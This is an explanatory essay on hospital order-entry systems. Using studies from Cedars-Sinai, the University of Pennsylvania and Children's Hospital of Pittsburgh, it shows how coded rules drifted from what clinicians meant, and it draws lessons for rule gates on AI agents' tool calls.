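# What hospital order-entry systems show about turning human intent into machine-enforced rules, and what follows for AI agents

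## How a doctor's order becomes something a computer can check

Computerized provider order entry (CPOE) is software that replaces the handwritten order sheet. Clinicians use it to type orders for drugs, tests and care directly into a hospital's computer system. Each order has to fit a set of fields, and coded rules can check it against the patient's record and a database of drug information before anyone acts on it. In *Care Provider Order Entry (CPOE)*, Ozdas and Miller (2007) name El Camino Hospital in California, in the early 1970s, as possibly the first American hospital where such a system lasted and most physicians used it. They trace much of the early research to academic centers in Indiana, Boston and Utah.

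Order entry is also a long and unusually well-documented attempt to turn what professionals mean into rules that a machine enforces. Hospitals had to write down, field by field, practices that staff had kept in their heads, and researchers observed the results on the wards. Companies that deploy AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software) now face a similar job. An agent acts through tool calls, which are individual requests to a piece of software, such as "cancel this booking". Some companies put a policy gate in front of the tools, a program that checks each call against coded rules and allows or blocks it. The people who write those rules usually start from policies meant for human readers, as the hospitals did.

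### One order on paper and on screen

One morning, a doctor decides that a patient with a chest infection needs an antibiotic and writes "amoxicillin 500 tid x 7d" on the order sheet ("tid" means three times a day). Any nurse or pharmacist in the hospital can act on this order, although it omits the unit, the route and the time of the first dose. They know that 500 means milligrams because the usual adult doses of amoxicillin are hundreds of milligrams. The patient is eating, so the pharmacist sends capsules. The nurse knows that the ward gives three-times-a-day drugs at 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, and judges whether this patient can wait until 14:00 for the first dose. Order-entry software lacks this background knowledge, so the doctor has to supply it at the keyboard or the designer has to build it in beforehand.

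| Field | What the doctor wrote | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | amoxicillin | one product from the hospital's list |
| Dose | 500 | 500 |
| Unit | nothing | milligrams |
| Route | nothing | by mouth |
| Frequency | tid | 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, or else every eight hours |
| Start | nothing | now, or the next scheduled time |
| Stop | 7d | a date and time, or a number of doses |

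The last row can change how many doses the patient gets. Seven days at three doses a day makes 21 doses. If the patient takes the first one at 14:00 on Monday, and the software counts Monday as day one and ends the order at midnight on Sunday, the patient gets 20. Missing one capsule of amoxicillin hardly matters, but missing a dose of some other drugs does. A nurse with a paper chart can decide on the day when the order should end, by judgment or by asking, but the programmer has to decide in advance for every drug and every patient.

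A structured field accepts only certain kinds of value, such as a unit or a route, and the computer can act on its contents. Most systems also let users type free text in a comment or note. If the doctor types "skip if vomiting" there, people can read it, but the system's rules do not interpret it. To save typing, designers give many fields a default, a value that applies unless the user changes it. If the start field defaults to "next scheduled time" and that time is three hours away, a hurried doctor can order a three-hour wait without thinking about it.

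Ozdas and Miller describe order entry as a fixed sequence. The user logs in, selects the patient, creates or changes orders, reviews them and gives final acceptance. The orders then go straight to the pharmacy, laboratory or radiology department. Wears (2016) points out in *Unintended Consequences of CPOE* that paper orders went through another stage, in which nurses and unit secretaries would "fiddle" with an order, refining it and translating it into the hospital's technical language before sending it on. Sociologists call this articulation work. Designers tend to miss it, partly because the people who do it have lower status than the people who sign the orders.

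Some of the changes staff made to orders were substantial. The Washington Post reported in 2005 on a doctor who had made the same tenfold dosing error for years while nurses corrected it. The case supports both computer checks and review by nurses. A nurse who did not know the doctor's habits could have given the dose as written, and a computer that rejected the order would at least have exposed the error. But the nurses knew what the doctor meant, and they saw the paper order before the patient received the dose. A hospital that sends orders directly to the pharmacy removes the nurses' review, usually without having decided to.

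### Writing one rule

The coded rules that check an order against patient data and drug knowledge, and then warn, suggest or block, go by the name of decision support. A simple one for the amoxicillin order might run:

> IF the ordered drug is a penicillin AND the patient's allergy list includes penicillin, THEN show a warning and require a reason before the order can proceed.

Whoever writes a rule to catch penicillin orders for allergic patients has to make several decisions, most of them medical. The condition "is a penicillin" requires a list of drugs. Amoxicillin and the combination products that contain it belong on the list, but whether to include cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, depends on how much risk the hospital will tolerate. The condition "allergy list includes penicillin" depends on how staff filled in the list. Some patients report an upset stomach as an allergy.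 An admitting nurse may have typed "swelled up after penicillin" into a free-text note without updating the list. An empty list can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

A rule also specifies an action. In the rule above, the action is a soft stop, a warning the user can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. Proceeding despite the warning is called an override, and clinicians do it very often. The rule's author could instead have chosen a hard stop, which blocks the order until a stated condition is met or another person intervenes. Other rules set a precondition, something that must be true before the system allows an action, such as a recorded weight before anyone can order a drug for a child. Clinicians who are blocked may use a workaround, a way of getting the job done that the designers did not intend.

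Suppose the hospital makes the penicillin rule a hard stop. A patient whose "allergy" was a bout of nausea at age six then cannot have the best drug for a serious infection. This is a wrong block, in which a rule stops an action that its authors would have wanted to allow. For the patient whose allergy is recorded in the free-text note, no warning appears and the order goes through. This is a missed case, in which a rule allows an action that its authors would have wanted to stop. Both are specification failures, in which the software correctly applies its rule but the rule differs from what the institution meant.

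Careful planning reduces such failures, but Ozdas and Miller doubt that it can eliminate them. They estimate, from experience and not measurement, that a team can design perhaps 80 to 90% of the right functions in advance, given months of sessions with future users. The team misses the rest because clinicians in meetings describe an idealized version of their job and leave out the interruptions. Developers describe an idealized system in return, and then code what they described.

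### Why hospitals adopted order entry

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*. According to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003), the report concluded that avoidable errors killed up to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and that better information systems could prevent many of these errors. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large employers that buy health insurance for their workers, made order entry one of its three patient safety goals. Its standard required 75% of a hospital's doctors to order prescriptions and tests electronically. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reported that less than 1% of private hospitals fully met Leapfrog's standards at the time. A 2000 California law required hospitals to have plans, including new technology, to eliminate or substantially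 reduce medication errors by 2005.

Federal money made the larger difference to adoption. The HITECH Act of 2009 set aside up to $29 billion over ten years for electronic health records, and hospitals that wanted a share had to install order entry with checks for allergies and drug interactions. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 9% of general hospitals had a basic record system with order entry for drugs in 2008, and 44% had one in 2012. By the time of a later review, *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, nine in ten US hospitals used a government-certified record system.

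### The evidence that it reduces errors

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, an influential study at a large American teaching hospital, Bates and colleagues (1998) counted serious medication errors that reached patients, whether or not they caused harm. They counted for six months on six medical and surgical units before computerized order entry, then for nine months after it was introduced. The rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Most of the drop was in errors that could have injured a patient but didn't, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Errors that did injure patients fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a change that could easily be due to chance. Half of the units in the second period also had a team program that changed the pharmacists' role, but it added no measurable benefit.

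Nuckols and colleagues later pooled 16 such studies, all in hospitals treating adults, and found that order entry was associated with 54% fewer medication errors. In the six studies that also counted injuries from errors, those injuries fell by 53%. The reviewers excluded illegible and incomplete orders where they could, so typed text alone does not explain the result. But 13 of the 16 studies compared the same hospital before and after the change, so any other improvement in the meantime would be counted as an effect of the software. A secondary finding was that systems with decision support did not do significantly better than systems without it. This comparison rests on few studies, but it leaves open how much of the benefit comes from coded rules and how much from the form.

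Other estimates range from modest to very large. ECRI's *CPOE Systems Can Substantially Reduce Medication Errors* (2013) cites a calculation that order entry made an error 48% less likely and averted about 17.4 million errors in US hospitals in one year. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Electronic prescribing systems and their impact on patient safety in hospitals* (2021) cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which prescribing errors fell by 76%, and a second review in which nine of ten studies found a significant reduction. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) notes that results varied widely among the studies behind the 76% figure. It pools randomized trials and finds a 15% reduction after excluding three outliers from the original twelve. Most of those trials tested some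 form of decision support rather than the move from paper to order entry, so the 15% figure does not measure the effect of that move.

One of the twelve did test the move from paper. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, had the wards of an Australian children's hospital switch in random order, so that they could compare wards that had switched with wards still on paper. They reviewed 35,260 medication orders. In the first 70 days after a ward switched, its overall rate of prescribing errors did not improve, and errors with the potential for significant harm rose by 62%. After a year, the overall rate was 36% lower than on paper, but potentially harmful errors had only returned to about their original rate. Orders that duplicated a drug the child was already getting were still 48% more common than on paper. The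 one-year figures have no randomized comparison because every ward had switched by then.

Order entry seems to reduce medication errors once staff are used to it. The evidence that it reduces injuries is weaker, and the first months can be dangerous. Some hospitals also delivered drugs faster. In February 2003, within weeks of the field's most famous failure, Ohio State University's *Patients Benefit When Doctor Uses Computer, Not Paper, To Write Prescriptions* announced that order entry had cut the time from a drug order to its delivery by 64% and eliminated errors from misread handwriting.

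### Cedars-Sinai, October 2002 to January 2003

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the largest private hospital in the western United States, wrote its own system, Patient Care Expert, instead of buying a proven one. Doctors said they had heard it cost $34 million, but hospital officials said that figure was too high. The system went into use in October 2002. By January 2003, more than 400 doctors had voted to urge the hospital to halt it until its problems were fixed, and the hospital suspended it. Digital Health, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that a patient with heart failure did not get the pills his doctor had ordered until he mentioned it to a nurse, and that a baby received a local anesthetic for a circumcision a day early.

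Participants and later writers disagree about what went wrong. Hospital officials denied any threat to safety and said the system was too hard to use and orders took too long. Doctors told the Los Angeles Business Journal, in *Doctors Making Transition Into Paperless World*, that prescriptions that once took seconds now took minutes. The information chief of a Boston hospital, writing in the blog geekdoctor (2008), agreed that the software was slow and added that the workflow was so confusing that nurses did not know when doctors had placed orders and asked them to place the same order several times. eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported that the hospital's own review had found problems in clinical and administrative workflows. The Hospitalist, which called the episode a "full-blown staff rebellion", also mentioned poor training and intrusive queries from the decision support.

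The word "rebellion" suggests a political explanation too. A mandatory field takes a decision away from the doctor and gives it to whoever designed the form, and 400 physicians with a vote are well placed to object. No account of the affair makes it possible to tell whether they revolted over lost authority or lost time, and each grievance could easily have made the other worse. California Healthline reported in *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006* that the board then put order entry by physicians on hold but went ahead with automating registration, admissions, discharge and the orders that nursing units send to other departments.

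### Nine types of unintended consequence

It is hard to generalize from a single failed rollout with half a dozen explanations. A group at Oregon Health & Science University took a more systematic approach and deliberately chose hospitals where order entry had succeeded. In *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006) used a card sort to group 79 examples of harmful surprises from an expert panel, then revised the groups to fit 245 more examples from fieldwork at five hospitals. A team that included physicians, a nurse and a pharmacist spent 390 hours observing 142 people at work, conducted 32 formal interviews, and met 36 times to agree on what counted as an unintended consequence and which type it was.

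In *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (2007), Ash, Sittig and colleagues next asked how widespread these problems were. They reached 265 of the 561 US hospitals listed as having order entry, found that 89 of those did not have it, and interviewed someone by telephone at the other 176. The table lists the nine types in order of how often they appeared in the fieldwork, with the share of respondents who rated each one moderately to very important.

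| Type | What the researchers saw | Moderately to very important |
|---|---|---|
| More or new work | required entries, alerts to answer, extra time | 72% |
| Workflow | a mismatch between the system and the way people work | 88% |
| System demands | endless maintenance, training and new hardware | 82% |
| Persistence of paper | printouts used as temporary notes | not in the survey |
| Communication | staff assume that an entered order has reached the right person | 84% |
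| Emotions | strong feelings, often hostile at first | 80% |
| New kinds of errors | for example, a click on the adjacent patient or drug | 47% |
| Shifts in power | doctors lose autonomy to nurses, IT staff and administrators | 36% |
| Overdependence | disorder when the system goes down | 83% |

None of the ratings correlated with the number of years a hospital had used order entry, which ranged from six months to 25 years. This suggests that the problems are not limited to newly installed systems. It is consistent with the improvement that Westbrook and colleagues measured, since a hospital's error rate can fall while its staff still have good reason to complain about workflow. The two low figures may be underestimates. Most respondents were information technology staff with a clinical background, and Ash and colleagues suggest that such people may not notice that power has shifted towards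 them, or may consider new errors minor because someone usually catches them. A well-known study that questioned the doctors who placed the orders at a Pennsylvania hospital listed 22 ways in which the system made errors more likely.

### Telling a bad rule from a bad screen

The nine types are awkward for learning about rules because most of them mix different kinds of problems. "Workflow", for example, includes both a slow computer and a rule that contradicts hospital policy. A rough test for separating them is whether the problem would still occur in the same hospital with fast machines, clear screens and fully trained staff. If it would not, it was not a specification failure, even if it caused serious harm.

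This test excludes much of the Cedars-Sinai story, including the minutes lost on each prescription. It also excludes the click on the adjacent patient's name and many of the early complaints in Westbrook and colleagues' hospital, where staff interviewed in the first weeks blamed their own inexperience and had largely stopped mentioning it six months later. Other problems still count. *Computerized provider order entry adoption*, a later paper from the Oregon group, lists five workflow problems, one of which is that the systems were "poorly reflecting organizational policy and procedure". That is close to a definition of specification failure. A respondent at one hospital told Ash and colleagues that computers force people to think "in black and white and patients are in the gray". The two incidents at Cedars-Sinai cannot be classified. The anesthetic given a day early might have come from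 a mistyped date, a default or a scheduling rule, and the press reports do not give the cause.

A single accident often has both kinds of cause. Wears discusses a 60-year-old woman with cancer and damaged kidneys. Her doctors wanted a CT scan with oral contrast dye but no intravenous dye, which can harm the kidneys further. An intern new to the hospital searched a long list of scans, chose "CT Abdomen and Pelvis with contrast", and ordered the oral dye separately, but the entry she chose already included both oral and intravenous dye. The patient received both. Her creatinine, a blood measure that rises as the kidneys fail, went from 1.6 to 3.1, and she stayed in the hospital for six more days.

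Wears acknowledges that the list was badly designed, but he thinks the more serious fault was the system's assumption that a doctor enters a complete and exact order and a department carries it out. An experienced nurse who received the same request on paper might have asked whether the team wanted oral contrast, intravenous, both or neither. Order entry passed the job of clarifying the request to an intern who had never ordered a scan there before. A better label on the list would have helped her with this order, but it would not have given anyone the job of questioning the next one.

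## Orders that did not fit the form at a Pennsylvania hospital

The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had used order entry for about five years when Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the university, began asking its young doctors about stress and prescribing mistakes. He did not expect the software to be one of the causes, but it came up in the interviews, so he and his colleagues added questions about it to their survey. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) described 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

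The researchers worked at the 750-bed hospital from 2002 to 2004. They held 32 interviews and five focus groups, followed 16 doctors and nurses through their work, and watched three pharmacists review orders. They also surveyed the house staff (interns and residents). The 261 who answered were 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system. (The paper gives the eligible group as 291, but its breakdown by year of training adds up to 297, and 261 is 88% of 297.) The table shows how many had encountered each problem in the previous three months.

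| Problem | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the order screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Used the order screen to find the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Canceled a drug hours late because of the fragmented display | 51% | 22% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
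| Felt unsure which drugs a patient was on | 72% | 46% |
| Ordered late because the system was down | 84% | 47% |
| Had difficulty specifying a drug or ordering one off the hospital's list | 92% | 55% |

The researchers claim more in their abstract than these figures support. They write that three quarters of the house staff had observed each error risk, and that the risks therefore occurred weekly or more often. But the survey covered only ten of the 22 risks. The share of respondents who had ever met a given problem ranged from 51% to 92%, and only the last problem in the table affected a majority several times a week. The percentages also don't count events, because several doctors could have noticed the same gap in one patient's antibiotics.

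Koppel and colleagues attribute ten of the risks to information scattered among computer systems that did not share it, and twelve to "machine rules that do not correspond to work organization or usual behaviors". The twelve include small type, frequent crashes and screens without the patient's name, all of which better equipment would fix, so the category is broader than the specification failures its name suggests. Some of the clearest cases of a rule differing from what the hospital meant are among the other ten.

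### Stock sizes read as doses

At this hospital, many doctors who wanted to start an unfamiliar drug at its usual low dose looked for that dose on the order screen. But the sizes listed there reflected what the pharmacy had chosen to buy and store. Koppel and colleagues give the example of a drug with usual doses of 20 or 30 mg that the pharmacy stocks only in 10 mg units. Some doctors take the 10 mg on the screen for the lowest effective dose and order it. They mean to order the usual low dose, but the system records 10 mg and the patient gets a half or a third of the right amount.

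Such an order looks normal because the pharmacy stocks the drug in that size and the dose is too low to trigger a rule against overdoses. A pharmacist who notices the low dose may assume that the doctor is being cautious. The pharmacy's information was accurate, but doctors used it for a purpose the pharmacy hadn't intended. A heading such as "sizes in stock" might have prevented most of these errors, so the problem was more one of screen design than of a bad rule. Still, someone at the hospital needed to decide what a list of doses should contain, and the hospital filled it from the purchasing records instead.

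### One change, two orders

Suppose a patient takes a drug every eight hours and the doctor wants to change it to every six. On the Pennsylvania system, the doctor had to enter the new order and then separately cancel the old one. If the doctor forgot to cancel, both orders stayed active, and the patient was due seven doses a day (four under the new order and three under the old) instead of the intended four.

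The doctor made a single decision, to replace one schedule with another, but the software only let doctors add or stop orders. It could not safely treat a second order for the same drug as a replacement for the first, because doctors sometimes want both. For example, a patient in pain may have one order for regular doses of a drug and another for extra doses as needed. So the system recorded two valid orders with no link between them.

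The display made this worse, because a doctor might have to look through 20 screens to see everything a patient was taking. A single screen would have helped her find the old order, but she would still have had to remember to look for it. A "replace" command would have recorded that the new order was meant to replace the old one. The system also didn't link procedures to the drugs that go with them, so if a doctor postponed a procedure, its drugs stayed active until somebody canceled each one. Westbrook and colleagues' Australian results show that duplicate orders are not limited to old software.

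When a patient went to surgery, the Pennsylvania hospital's system automatically canceled all earlier drug orders, which produced the opposite error. Surgeons entered new orders, which the system held as "suspended" until nurses in the recovery unit activated them. The pharmacy still sent nothing until a doctor went back into the system and reactivated each drug individually. Surgical residents admitted they sometimes overlooked this step. The system also relied on the patient's recorded location, so if nobody had logged a patient out of recovery, it suspended orders even when the doctor could see the patient on the ward.

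The rule was presumably meant to make doctors reconsider every drug after an operation, since an operation changes what a patient needs. But it was coded as a series of confirmations, and missing one had the same effect as deciding to stop the drug.

### An approval that ran out

To limit antibiotic use, the hospital required house staff to get approval from an infectious disease specialist or a specialist pharmacist. An approval generally lasted three days, and before the third day the doctor was supposed to request an extension or change the treatment. On day two, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart.

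By then the doctors were ordering drugs mainly from the electronic chart, which contained no reminder. A doctor who intended a week of treatment could miss the sticker and never ask for the extension. The order would then lapse, and the patient would go without the antibiotic until someone noticed. Some gaps continued indefinitely, because a colleague who saw that the antibiotic had stopped could not tell whether that was intentional.

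This is a specification failure because it could happen even with fast machines, clear screens and trained staff. The hospital wanted an antibiotic to stop unless a doctor had considered it and still wanted it. The system stopped the drug unless a doctor had renewed it, whether or not anyone had considered it. The two rules have the same effect only if the doctor sees the reminder. Letting antibiotics continue until someone stopped them would have closed the gaps in treatment but given up the restraint that the hospital wanted. It would have been better to move the reminder to the screen where doctors order drugs, or to record why each course ended.

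### Requests with no matching field

Doctors also needed to order things that the form's designers had not listed. House staff said they often could not enter a modified test or a particular scan angle. They entered drugs outside the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs, in a separate part of the screen. Orders entered there might not reach the pharmacy, and nurses might not notice them.

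In one case, a doctor ordered a drug of this kind to prevent a patient's body from rejecting a transplanted organ. The system recorded the order, but it did not appear among the patient's medications or reach the pharmacy, and the patient went without the drug for six days. An outright refusal would have been safer, because the doctor would have known to call the pharmacy.

The system can also interpret an entry differently from how the doctor meant it. Late in the evening, a doctor asks for a blood test "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. The intern gets to a terminal at half past midnight and enters "tomorrow". The system calculates the date from the time of entry, so it schedules the test more than 30 hours away instead of six and a half. That rule is reasonable if doctors enter their own orders immediately.

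Adding fields did not always help. One change to the system required house staff to specify the diluent, the fluid in which a nurse gives an antibiotic. This made orders more complete, but it moved the decision from pharmacists to doctors who were less able to make it. Some antibiotics react badly with certain diluents, and many of the doctors did not know which ones. Pharmacists caught many of the resulting mistakes, which added to their work.

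### The critics and their answers

Supporters of order entry feared that the study would give hospitals a reason to delay adopting it. Eclipsys, which owned the software, objected that the study covered a first-generation system at a single hospital. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reports that Eclipsys had stopped selling the product in the late 1990s, though many hospitals still used it. *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors* (Bates, 2005) traces the software to the 1960s, when Lockheed developed it at the Mayo Clinic. Mayo found it too tedious and went back to paper, and the software then moved to El Camino Hospital, where it succeeded.

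Bates, who had led the 1998 study of serious medication errors, objected mainly that Koppel and colleagues had asked doctors what they noticed but had not counted errors, injuries, or the errors that the system prevented, so their work could not show whether patients were better or worse off. He noted that his own group in Boston had counted all errors, including those the software caused, and found a net fall of more than 80%.

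He is right that the Pennsylvania study cannot settle the overall effect. The paper had already acknowledged this, adding that hospital pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, so many of the errors may never have reached a patient. But the Boston figure does not easily apply to other hospitals, because it came from a system that the hospital had built for its own workflow. Bates himself thought that purchased systems might perform differently. *Defending Computerized Physician Order Entry From Its Supporters* (2006) adds that published error reductions often combine the effects of order entry and decision support, and that few hospitals with order entry had decision support at the time. In Pennsylvania, warnings about drug interactions appeared only on the pharmacy's computer.

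The age of the software explains some of the 22 risks much better than others. A newer display could replace the 20 screens and show the patient's name on every screen, but it would not fix a three-day approval whose reminder is on a paper chart. Koppel conceded to Chin that newer systems had fixed many of the old problems, but said he had seen them introduce new ones. In *Study*, a Relias Media trade article on the paper, he gave the example of newer software that required doctors to complete certain fields before moving to the next screen. Some doctors in a hurry made up entries that were harmless for the current order, but a colleague could later rely on them.

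Bates also argued that many of the problems had little to do with software, and wrote that the hospital should have corrected the misleading doses. This is a fair defense of the product. It also supports a broader reading of the study, because a hospital can install software that works as sold and still fill it with lists and rules that do not match its own intentions. Robert Wears, who later described the CT scan ordered with the wrong dye, made a related point with a co-author in an editorial that accompanied the study. They saw a failure of "not developing the right systems", as Broder quotes the editorial in *Study*, while others thought the systems had been built badly.

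The two sides nearly agreed on maintenance. Bates said his hospital had made thousands of changes after installation and should have put more resources into them. *Health IT Should Accept Criticism* (Baker, 2005) reports that Koppel could not recall a single improvement to the Pennsylvania system in two years of study. Baker also pointed out that vendors complained both that the faults belonged to an outdated product and that the study contained no surprises. These complaints seem a poor reason to dismiss the study, since they imply that the faults were already known, and many hospitals were still running the software. Hospitals can look for such faults before an accident happens, for instance by re-entering known bad orders as a test.

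*Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) examined 2,522 reports of medication errors at the ordering stage from six sites. Two pharmacists reviewed each report and judged that 1,308 were in some way related to order entry. In 171 of these, the system had actively contributed to the error. In the other 1,137, it had failed to prevent an error that a better system might have caught.

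Missing protection was therefore more than six times as common in these reports as active harm, which supports Bates's view that hospitals needed better order entry rather than less of it. But the reports are a poor basis for estimating rates, because they leave out errors that the software prevented and errors that nobody reported, and the reviewers could assign a cause in only 403 cases. The most common software-related faults were orders that did not arrive where they should have, wrong doses and duplicates. All of these were also on the list from the Pennsylvania hospital, whose software the critics had called obsolete.

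### The real order in the comment box

Doctors who cannot express an order in the form's fields often type it in a comment. Most forms still require a dose and a frequency, so the order can end up with two sets of instructions. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take 10 mg tablets of prednisone, a steroid, in falling doses: four tablets a day, then three, then two, then one, for three days each. The basic form has only one box for the dose and one for the frequency. The doctor leaves both at their defaults, one tablet once a day, sets the quantity at 30 tablets, and types the real schedule in the comment.

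| | Structured fields | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Dose on the first day | 10 mg | 40 mg |
| Tablets needed for 12 days | 12 | 30 |
| Who or what can act on it | dose-checking rules, and any label printed from the fields | a pharmacist, nurse or patient who reads it |

The computer checks a dose of 10 mg, although the patient will take four times as much on the first day. Even if the hospital has a rule that warns about high steroid doses in patients with diabetes, no warning appears. The pharmacist can see both versions. The quantity matches the comment, so she may work out what the doctor meant, or she may phone to ask. She then has to make sure the label carries the schedule from the comment. If she misses the comment and the patient follows the fields, he takes a quarter of the intended dose on day one and has 18 tablets left after 12 days.

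An order's fields can also be more dangerous to follow than its comment. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) describes an order for 500 mg extended-release tablets of Depakote, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The entry in the directions field was to take five tablets "as directed" and see the instructions. A note at the bottom of the prescription gave a divided schedule that began with one tablet every morning. Five may have been the daily total, but a patient who followed only the directions field could have taken 2,500 mg at once. Relying on the comment is no safer if staff miss it, as they did with a potassium order in one of the best-known overdose cases.

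*Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2014) identifies two main ways these contradictions arise. In one, as with the prednisone, the doctor accepts the defaults and types the real order in the comment. In the other, the fields and the comment agree at first, and then someone updates only one of them. For example, a doctor who renews an old prescription and doubles the dose in the field may leave the old dose in the comment. The pharmacist cannot apply a rule such as "trust the comment", because the comment is right in the prednisone order but out of date in the renewed one.

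The rate of contradictions depends on which prescriptions are counted. For *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009) asked pharmacists at one hospital to report contradictions for four months. The pharmacists reported 532 among 55,992 new prescriptions (0.95%), most often involving the dose. Prescriptions for inpatients had more than three times the odds of a contradiction. Turchin and colleagues looked only at prescriptions with a comment, excluding common comments that could not conflict with anything, such as "take with food". Their language-processing software found contradictions in 18.4% of about 954,000 prescriptions written over eight years at a Massachusetts health network. The software made mistakes, but two pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found 201 contradictions, a similar rate. An earlier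 review by some of the same researchers found contradictions in 16.1% of 2,914 prescriptions with free text.

The estimates of harm are less certain because they are judgments about what might have happened. Singh and colleagues thought that about 20% of the contradictions could have caused moderate to severe harm. In the earlier Massachusetts review, 83.8% of the contradictions could have led to an adverse event and 16.8% to a severe one, meaning a hospital admission or death. A pharmacist who calls the doctor prevents the harm, but these calls take time. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study in which about half of the patient directions on electronic prescriptions had at least one quality problem, and pharmacy staff spent significant effort finding and correcting these problems.

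Prescribers often use comments for information that already has a field, so adding more fields to the forms may not be enough. Relias Media's *Physician's Misuse of E-Prescription Fields Could Endanger Patients* describes a sample of 26,341 notes sent to American pharmacies in one week of 2013. Of these, 66.1% contained information that had a structured field in the national standard for electronic prescriptions. The notes came from 492 software systems, however, and doctors may not have been able to find every field in the standard on their screens.

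The Massachusetts system did have screens for decreasing and alternating doses, but doctors seldom used them. Turchin and colleagues suggest this was probably because the screens took a long time to complete and the decision support made little use of the entries. Doctors could instead describe the schedule in a sentence in the comment box, but the software could not reliably act on it. Even "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily" appeared in 832 different forms in one collection of prescriptions.

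The system's designers therefore tried to make the comments safer. In July 2006 they added "as directed" to the menu of frequencies, so that doctors could refer to the comment instead of choosing a frequency that contradicted it. About five months later, the number of contradictions in a monthly sample of about 10,000 prescriptions fell by an estimated 195, or roughly two percentage points. A pop-up reminder that the comment should not conflict with the fields, added in 2008, was associated with a further fall of about 145. There was no control group, but an unrelated change to the same screen had no measurable effect, which is consistent with the method working. Even in the best month, 15% of the prescriptions contained a contradiction.

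The "as directed" option also has a drawback that the falling rate does not show. It ends the contradiction by removing the frequency from the field. This makes the prescription clearer to a pharmacist but harder for the computer to check, because a rule can no longer multiply dose by frequency to find the daily total. Turchin and colleagues also mention an odd result from their earlier work on warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. Patients whose warfarin prescriptions contradicted themselves may have had fewer serious hemorrhages, possibly because pharmacists who noticed the conflict were more likely to talk to them about how to take the drug. If so, some patients could be worse off when there is no conflict for the pharmacist to notice.

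## A registration rule and urgent care at three children's hospitals

At Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, doctors expecting a very sick child from another hospital could not use the order form until the child had arrived and staff had registered him or her. The hospital introduced order entry in October 2002, the same month as Cedars-Sinai, and switched every department to it within six days. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), it hoped to be among the first American children's hospitals to put every order through a computer, and a study by its own staff found that injuries from drugs fell significantly afterwards. But its doctors also found that, among children transferred from other hospitals, the share who died had more than doubled.

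### A transferred child before and after the switch

Pittsburgh's transport team collected more than 1,000 patients a year. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a commentary on the deaths, gives the children's average age as nine months and notes that 57% needed intensive care.

Suppose the team is bringing in a baby in septic shock, where an infection makes blood pressure collapse. She urgently needs antibiotics and a vasoactive infusion, a continuous drip that raises blood pressure. The table compares how she would have received them under the two arrangements.

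| Step | On paper | With order entry |
|---|---|---|
| While the baby is traveling | doctors can write her orders | nobody can enter an order |
| When she arrives | staff can act on the orders they already have | staff register her, then a doctor starts entering orders |
| Placing an order | seconds | perhaps 10 to 20 clicks |
| Getting an urgent drug | a nurse makes it up from a drug cabinet on the unit | a nurse activates the order and the pharmacy processes it before anyone can have the drug |
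| Where the pharmacy dispenses drugs | a satellite pharmacy | the central pharmacy |

Much of this comes from a Relias Media interview with Joseph Carcillo, an intensive care doctor and co-author of the mortality study. He said that a doctor who saw a child get worse after one drug could not immediately order another, because the record was locked while the pharmacist was using it. The Hospitalist mentions frozen screens and a lack of working order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for common conditions. The study's critics also list the arrival rule and the move to the central pharmacy, so the two sides agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what it caused.

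The arrival rule delayed treatment by more than the time it took to register a child. Suppose the baby's journey lasts 40 minutes and the pharmacy needs 25 minutes to prepare her infusion. If a doctor can order the infusion when she sets out, it is ready before she arrives. If the doctor has to wait until she arrives, she waits 25 minutes plus the time it takes to register her and type the order. Staff used to do this work during the journey, but under the rule they did it while the child was in the hospital without treatment. The delay therefore depended on how long the later steps took, and the hospital had just made several of them longer.

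According to the Pittsburgh researchers quoted in Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), before the switch patients generally received antibiotics and other drugs within official time limits, but afterwards fewer than half received critical antibiotics and vasoactive infusions in time.

### The rise in deaths

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, tested whether order entry had reduced deaths among transferred children, using the records of 1,942 children over 18 months. In the 13 months before order entry began, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer.

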